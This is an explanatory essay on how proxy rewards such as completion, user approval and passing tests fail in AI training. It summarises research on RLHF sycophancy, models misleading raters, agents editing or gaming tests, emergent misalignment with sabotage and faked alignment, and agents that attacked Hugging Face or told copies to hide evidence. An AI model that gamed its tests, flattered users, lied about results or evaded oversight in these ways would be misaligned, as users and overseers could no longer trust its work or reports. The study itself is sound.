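### When software takes the course

An AI agent that can operate a web browser could complete an online course without the learner present. It could open every page, play the videos, answer the quizzes and press the "acknowledge" button. The log would show 100 percent completion, but the person named on the certificate would have learned nothing. Harder quizzes wouldn't make completion a better measure of that person's learning if the agent could answer those too.

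*The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a 2026 working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, using AI raised homework scores by 18 percent and cut homework time by about a third, while scores on closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Students who took up AI may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the Turkish experiment.

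*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, an education publisher. FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't been peer reviewed and doesn't establish how much students use AI for schoolwork. Both studies concern assignments, so they give little evidence of how many people have an agent take a whole course.

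Designers can make substitution harder. Chung and colleagues' software disabled copying and pasting, and they excluded students flagged for cheating. Most importantly, students could earn the certificate only by completing the homework for all ten modules and then passing the exam in person, which an agent couldn't take for them even if it could do the homework.

### Doesn't learning require completion?

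Defenders of completion can fairly say that nobody learns from a lesson they never open. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that greater engagement accounted for the better exam results. Tutor B's 60 percent is also a weakness that its higher average gain could hide.

A simple calculation shows when completion matters. Suppose each learner either finishes the whole course or learns nothing. Then

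average gain = share who finish × average gain of those who finish

Tutor B's finishers must have gained 20 points, since 0.60 × 20 is 12. If 80 percent of its learners finished and each gained as much, the average would rise to 16. Tutor A's finishers gained about 3.2 points, so its average would be only about 3.2 even if every learner finished. Completion is worth increasing as long as the lessons stay the same. But an agent rewarded for completion can change the lessons, and making them easier may raise the completion rate while reducing how much each finisher gains.

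Stricter completion rules may help, but they don't guarantee learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a mastery rule for mathematics practice. With the rule alone, students reached three correct answers in a row more often but didn't do better on a delayed test. The most encouraging delayed results came from combining the rule with an AI tutor, though these gains were only marginally significant and came mostly from material the students had practised.

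A designer can therefore use completion to find where learners give up, or require it alongside an exam as the Taipei course did.

### The costs of measuring learning

Learning gain is measured far too late to give feedback on each choice of problem. The Taipei students took their final exam after about five months. Harm can take even longer to appear. The Decoder reports that the average exam loss across the county in the Chinese study didn't reach about 10 percent until June 2025, because few students had used AI for long enough before then.

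It is also noisy. Suppose individual learners' gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. With *n* learners per tutor, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, roughly the size of a typical chance error, is

20 × √(2/*n*)

With 100 learners each, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 9-point difference between tutors A and B is about three times as large. The difference in completion, 95 against 60 percent, would be as clear with only 25 learners each. If the true difference in gain were 3 points instead of 9, the designer would need 900 learners each to see it as clearly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on these tutors, describes the same trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easier to learn from but also easier to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect learning more closely but are noisy.

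A tutor can also teach to the test. If it has next month's questions in advance, it can have the learner memorise 7/12 as the answer to 1/3 + 1/4. Changing the numbers prevents this, but a tutor could still drill one type of problem and neglect the rest of the subject. Macina and colleagues test transfer only to closely similar mathematics problems. Bastani and colleagues also matched each exam problem to a very similar practice problem, which should have made practice more likely to help, but the students with GPT Base still did worse.

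The first test also needs protection from gaming. A learner who deliberately fails it can show a large gain without learning anything, and a tutor that controls the test could make it needlessly hard. Macina and colleagues avoid this by measuring the simulated student's starting level before the tutor says anything.

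## User approval as the measure for a chatbot

Clicks, minutes and finished lessons show what people did, but a designer has to guess what each action meant. The designer can instead ask people whether an answer was good. Their ratings arrive within seconds, unlike an exam score, and can cover qualities that software can't easily record, such as whether an explanation was clear.

Chatbot developers collect ratings by paying people to compare answers and by giving users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings are a proxy for how much the answers help.

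### From comparisons to a reward

A chatbot writes far more answers in training than people could rate. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives every answer a score. Developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

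probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. Suppose raters choose A over B 73 percent of the time. The formula gives 0.73 when *d* is 1, so A should score one point more than B. If raters prefer B to a third answer, C, equally often, B should score one point more than C. A then scores two points more than C, and the formula predicts that raters would choose A over C 88 percent of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

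Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this affects sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In their idealised version of training, an answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × *e*ᵝʳ

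where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. The untrained chatbot agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user 80 percent of the time. Raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer, choosing it in 60 percent of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points. With β = 1, the trained chatbot agrees 27 percent of the time. With β = 5 it agrees 65 percent of the time, and with β = 10, 94 percent. Strong training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into something the chatbot nearly always does. A chatbot that never agreed in the first place wouldn't change, because training would have nothing to amplify.

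The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to choose from. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less common.

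### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, another case of training on approval. OpenAI said in its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail in a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

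Adding a useful signal to the reward can teach a chatbot to flatter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and the chatbot learns to flatter even though neither signal has become less accurate.

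Besides praising people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. The company's offline tests, run on fixed sets of prompts before release, had generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

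The user trial measured usage, thumbs ratings and preferences between answers. It was a weak check on the reward because the ratings and preferences, like the reward, measured approval. The expert testing came closer to a held-out measure, which is a measure of the real job that isn't used in training.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, then restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, add an optional trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even if user trials looked good.

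OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The new signal probably contributed to the flattery, but how much is unknown.

### Why people approve of bad answers

Sometimes the rater is mistaken about the answer. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they can move out without giving notice, and the relieved tenant presses thumbs-up. They would take the rating back if they learned that the lease requires two months' notice.

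In other cases the rater is right about liking the answer, but pleasing the rater isn't the chatbot's purpose. For example, someone who has quarrelled with their sister asks who was at fault, and the chatbot blames the sister. The user likes this answer and may go on liking it for years, although good advice would have been to apologise.

To tell these failures apart, a designer can ask whether the rating would change if the rater learned the relevant facts. This matters because a repair for one failure may not fix the other. Approval is a good measure for some jobs, such as writing a birthday poem, where pleasing the person who asked is most of the job. Even for other requests, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out.

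### Convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on mistaken raters. The experiment trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The rewards came from two reward models, one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge pairs of answers, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study.

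The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 student programmers to judge the programs, with a bonus for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
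| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

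A later check of the code casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories. Training could therefore still reward persuasive answers but had little way to reward correct ones. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

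Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward, this time with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the stories again, most of this gain disappeared, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people.

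The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and the check doesn't change that. But the experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which can happen in practice when a question is too hard for raters to check. It doesn't show that training on ratings usually makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large, but they accept that such training creates an incentive to mislead.

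### Advice that people like

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) gives stronger evidence about approval that isn't a mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. A random half got a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that didn't.

On a scale of 1 to 7, people who used the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would choose the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

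In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where users of the website Reddit had judged the person in the wrong. Each read one reply and wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who read an endorsing one. Believing that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to its effect on participants' judgement.

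Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". So the two failures can occur together, because a person can like the advice and wrongly think it impartial.

The experiments had no neutral version, so the differences combine the effect of endorsement with the effect of criticism. They also measured intentions immediately after a single conversation. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right.

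Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the average was 47 percent. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which companies have since replaced. Huang and colleagues' tests of newer models combined flattery with other faults, so they don't show whether these rates have fallen.

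### Users who are easier to please

An average rating can also hide differences between users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

Both failures appeared. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, because users who believed it approved. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they wanted encouragement and gave it a thumbs-up.

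The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second setting respond this way, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Because the model was rewarded for pleasing each user, it learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it gave harmful advice to all of those users and nobody else, an inspector reading 100 random conversations would expect to find only two bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

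The researchers chose these settings because they expected trouble, and they wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would rate a chatbot this way. It does show that a model can learn from approval of harmful answers even when few users give it, provided the model can recognise those users. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

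Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason to separate users from raters. A person who believes that antibiotics cure colds may ask a chatbot whether they do and then reward it for agreeing, whereas a separate rater might not share that belief. They therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, but they haven't tested this.

### Expert raters

One remedy for mistaken approval is to have experts rate the answers and give them time to check. A housing lawyer would have rejected the tenant's answer immediately. Wen and colleagues also report that models trained on correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. But the evaluators in that study had relevant experience and still accepted many faulty answers under time pressure. Expertise helps only if the rater can check the answer in the time available, which makes each rating more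 expensive.

Experts can help with the sister's quarrel because they have no stake in it, but the developer has to ask them the right question. If asked which answer the user would prefer, an expert may correctly pick the flattering one. Asking which answer gives better advice is closer to what the chatbot is meant to do. Even then, raters may favour agreement out of politeness or sympathy. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

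### Help for raters

Developers can also give raters tools, such as a second model that criticises the answer, writes test cases for a program or argues the opposite side in a debate. In the reading task, such a tool could point out that a quotation doesn't appear in the story. Wen and colleagues recommend research on these tools but didn't try them, and they note that most earlier work hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

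Williams and colleagues tested using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather, which the filter detected less reliably. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

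Better information helps users less if they simply enjoy being told they were right. It might help a little, since Cheng and colleagues found that answers endorsing the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A tool could supply that view before users rate the answer, but they could still prefer the flattering one.

### Ratings given later

A designer can instead wait to ask for the user's approval until the consequences are known. The traveller whose booking failed will find out at the airport at the latest, and the tenant will hear from the landlord. Waiting works well for mistakes like these, which users eventually discover, but it doesn't help with a wrong answer that the user never has reason to check.

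Delaying the rating is less reliable when the user likes bad advice. The person who blamed their sister may see the continuing silence as proof that the chatbot was right. The advice has then changed the judgement of the person who will later rate it, much as a recommender can change the tastes of the users who judge its choices. Williams and colleagues built a setting where simulated users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice but before any damage appeared. Some had tried something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good experience, so the chatbot learned to encourage it.

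After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of and errors they discover, but it still measures users' approval.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the agreeing answer's lead and keep agreement at its original 20 percent, so the existing sycophancy would remain. The method also needs a detector for answers that endorse false beliefs, and the researchers warn that training could exploit the detector's errors. A developer can use medical evidence to check whether antibiotics cure colds, but has no comparable way to decide who was right in a family quarrel.

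## Tests passed as the measure for coding agents

An automatic test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected answer. A coding agent can't use flattery to pass a test, as a chatbot can to get a good rating from a person. Developers write tests anyway, so using them to reward an agent takes almost no extra work. Tests also run quickly and usually give the same result every time. They therefore look like the safest measure a designer could choose.

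SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, scores agents by tests passed on real problems from open-source projects. The agent reads a description of the problem and changes the code. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, while others check that the rest of the software still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published in 2024 with an improved version of the benchmark, states the underlying assumption that a change solves the problem if the first group of tests passes. This assumption can be wrong, and correct code can also fail the tests.

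### Two tests for a leap year

In training, the usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and writes tests for 2023 and 2024. A function that returns true for every even year passes both. Over a span of 1,000 years, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign true or false to the years, and 2⁹⁹⁸ of them pass the two tests, but only one is right. Testing another year halves the number that pass, but at least one wrong function will pass until the tests cover every year.

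Two tests may be enough to check a function written by a human programmer, who is trying to make it correct and will rarely produce one that works only on the two inputs tested. Rewarding an agent for passing the tests doesn't give it that aim. It can pass by storing the two expected answers, or by changing the tests if it has access to them.

Correct code can fail tests for trivial reasons. If the agent names its function `leap_year` but the tests call `is_leap`, a name the developer never mentioned, the reward is 0.

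A test that rejects correct work also encourages gaming. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task whose tests no honest solution can pass, and training reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. Fifteen honest attempts score 0, and one that games the tests scores 1. The average is 1/16, so training makes the gaming attempt more likely and the honest ones less likely. If all 16 had been honest, the agent would have learned nothing from the task.

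### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Tests like this are common even in carefully checked benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that software engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

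In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't give. One set of tests looked for a function called *get_annotation*, although an agent could fix the problem without creating a function of that name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three. Another 5.1 percent of the problems had other flaws.

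About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. If they can't be passed without cheating, an agent that solved every other problem would score 84 percent. The best published score had just reached 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure further improvement. The limit could be even lower, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3.

Models could pass some of these tests anyway if their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, apparently from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that recent models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the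 benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher put it at 4.1 percent.

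The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It is hard to say how much of that rise reflects better programming. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### How often agents game the tests

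METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) was an early report of leading models gaming their scores. On a set of research-engineering tasks where the agent could see the scoring program, o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 percent. On a larger and more general set, METR found only 8 cases in 1,087 runs. METR suspected that gaming was more common on the first set because the agent could see the scoring program, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

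Counts like these depend on someone recognising the gaming. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with another. They told the agent to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any that were wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. They made two versions of each of 103 short programming problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks. For SWE-bench, they removed any altered test that the original fix still passed.

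GPT-5 passed 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. On tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. Rates were much lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of those with one changed answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

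Models gamed the impossible version of a SWE-bench task more often when the original task was easier. The researchers suggest this is because even cheating on a complex task requires understanding a lot of code.

These percentages apply only when a task is impossible. If 5 tasks in 100 have tests that no honest solution can pass and the agent games 54 percent of those, it games about 3 tasks in 100. With 15 such tasks, it games about 8. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive. A programmer who found that a test contradicted the description might reasonably guess that the test was more up to date, though the instruction to stop weakens that excuse.

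METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that the agent had cheated in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Nobody had made these tasks impossible on purpose. The true rate may be higher, because detection is imperfect. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for gaming in records of agents' work, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of cases on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

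### Are stronger agents worse?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem to report the opposite. They gave agents a description of a larger piece of software and a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. A second set, which the agents never saw, checked whether the features worked together as a user would need. The researchers measure gaming by the gap:

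gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes all the visible tests and 70 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 points. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models.

The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A small model may fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together, even if it isn't gaming the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues assume that a genuine solution to the visible part would also pass the hidden part, which is more plausible for a strong model than for a weak one. The gap is a good warning that the visible score is too high, but it doesn't show whether the cause is gaming or incompetence. ImpossibleBench can distinguish the two, though only by studying an unusual situation.

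### Changing the instructions and the access

Better test conditions can greatly reduce gaming. The table shows how GPT-5's rate changed on tasks with conflicting tests.

| Change | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
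| Tests hidden from the agent | SWE-bench | 54% | near 0% |

The loose instructions already told the model not to modify the tests. The strict ones also told it to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape its code to pass. These additions nearly eliminated gaming on short problems, except by o3, whose gaming rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. They made much less difference on SWE-bench.

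The option to stop, which ended the task as soon as the agent reported a fault, helped OpenAI's models far more than Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests worked for all the models, but the models then solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance, though agents could still write code that recognised the tests.

Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, also increased gaming, but by less. It raised the gaming rate on impossible tasks from 33 to 38 percent and the average pass rate on fair tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

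These changes affect how an agent behaves after training. A developer who rewards an agent for passing tests still has to deal with what it learns from that reward. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned during training to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming also makes it harder to know what a model can do. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

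| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure to the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and notes that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

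An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. Excluding the six tasks it cheated on gives 50 percent, but leaves only four tasks. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done those six tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. The data can't show which assumption is right, because the model never finished those tasks honestly.

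METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities probably weren't far beyond those of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. A reliable measurement would have been useful because METR was trying to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research.

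### Altering the score itself

An agent that stores the expected answers exploits the tests as the developer wrote them. Editing the tests is tampering, which means altering the process that produces the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changing the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward, from changing that function's input.

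A vacuum cleaner can game its reward function in three ways. It can dump dirt and collect it again, which exploits a badly chosen function without altering it. It can rewrite its software to count each unit of dirt as ten, which changes the function. It can also cover its camera lens, which leaves the function intact but gives it false information about the floor.

A better reward function solves only the dumping problem. Even a perfect leap-year test is useless if the agent can rewrite it, so the designer also has to protect the test and the information it uses. That protection has to block every way of tampering, as the trial of read-only tests showed. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for designs in which tampering wouldn't help an agent achieve its goal, so it has no reason to try.

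In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been struggling with tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

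### From gaming to other misconduct

An agent that learns to game one test may also game other kinds of task. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or pass by manipulating the test program. They checked the arithmetic separately, so they knew how often a pass was false. They first trained models to imitate example solutions, then used reinforcement learning. Models learned to game the test when as few as 1 percent of the examples contained gaming. The behavior reappeared during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who collects 10,000 examples from another model and misses 100 bad ones could therefore create the same problem.

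A model that learns to game tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to game tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process that could be gamed. The model learned to game them and also began to do things the training hadn't rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting gaming, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

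Gaming the tests seems to have caused the change. Misconduct rose sharply when the model learned to game the tests during training, and preventing the gaming also prevented the misconduct. Ordinary safety training, which used conversations as examples, was less successful. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent, so a developer who tested only its conversation would have missed the problem. More varied safety training worked better.

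The researchers also told the model, in its training instructions, that gaming was acceptable. It still learned to game the tests, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. They think that a model which games tests against its instructions comes to treat itself as a system that misbehaves, and that permission prevents this. The result is useful because developers can't be sure of finding every faulty test, but code from a model trained this way still can't be trusted.

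*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could learn the same lesson in advance. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour, then on the 103 short problems from ImpossibleBench. A control model trained on the same problems in an environment without the loopholes. The documents didn't stop gaming from spreading to other misconduct, so permission in the instructions seems to have an effect that training on such documents beforehand doesn't.

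### Does the agent want the reward?

Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that pursue reward as a goal, but a trained model need not have that goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward changes a policy during training but doesn't have to become something the policy seeks. Similarly, the dumping cleaner learned only that dumping was a good choice on a clean floor. An agent that has learned to store expected answers may do so on familiar tasks without looking for new ways to raise its score or ever considering tampering.

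This is a good reason not to assume that every agent that games a test will try to seize control of its scorer. But the measure is no safer for the developer, who receives the same broken code whatever the agent wants. Some recent agents also do aim at the score in a practical sense, such as those in the Hugging Face incident, which reasoned about how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Their goal may have been to pass the test they were taking, which is narrower than a lasting desire for reward but was enough to cause the attack.

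*Natural Emergent Misalignment* raises a different concern, because its model also misbehaved in ways that would not raise a test score. If gaming tests teaches a model to misbehave more generally, the harm doesn't depend on whether the model is seeking reward.

### Will better tests and newer models be enough?

Developers can write more tests, hide some from the agent and repair those that reject correct work. OpenAI notes that AI models now make faulty tests easier to find. Giving GPT-5 a simple way to opt out of a task cut its cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and only slightly reduced its performance on fair tasks.

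There is weaker evidence that newer models alone will solve the problem. Newer Claude models did better than an older one in ImpossibleBench, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released much later, set METR's record for detected cheating. METR says that prompts and task wording affect the rate, so comparisons between studies are unreliable. It also warns that a fall in visible misconduct could mean that models have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI found and reported the incidents.

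### Do laboratory results carry over?

In the experiments on wider misconduct, researchers gave models information about gaming or chose tasks that were easy to game. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that gaming spread to new tasks in several experiments but to broader misconduct in only some of them. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations in its review of leading companies' models. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case where agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

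The evidence for gaming is stronger than the evidence for its spread, since METR found gaming on ordinary long tasks. Impossible tasks are also less artificial than they sound. OpenAI's audits found many tests that honest work could hardly pass, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had met impossible tasks that nobody had planned. Anthropic's experiment is more relevant than one built entirely for the purpose because it used real training tasks, but its model had received information about gaming beforehand. The experiment shows that gaming can spread in realistic training but doesn't establish how often this happens.

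## What the failed measures have in common and where they differ

| Count | Real job | Cheapest way to raise the count | Who controls the count | How the failure showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items ticked | An answer that helps the person who asked | Mention more of the listed items | A judge model that reads the reply | Judges who couldn't see the checklist preferred the untrained model |
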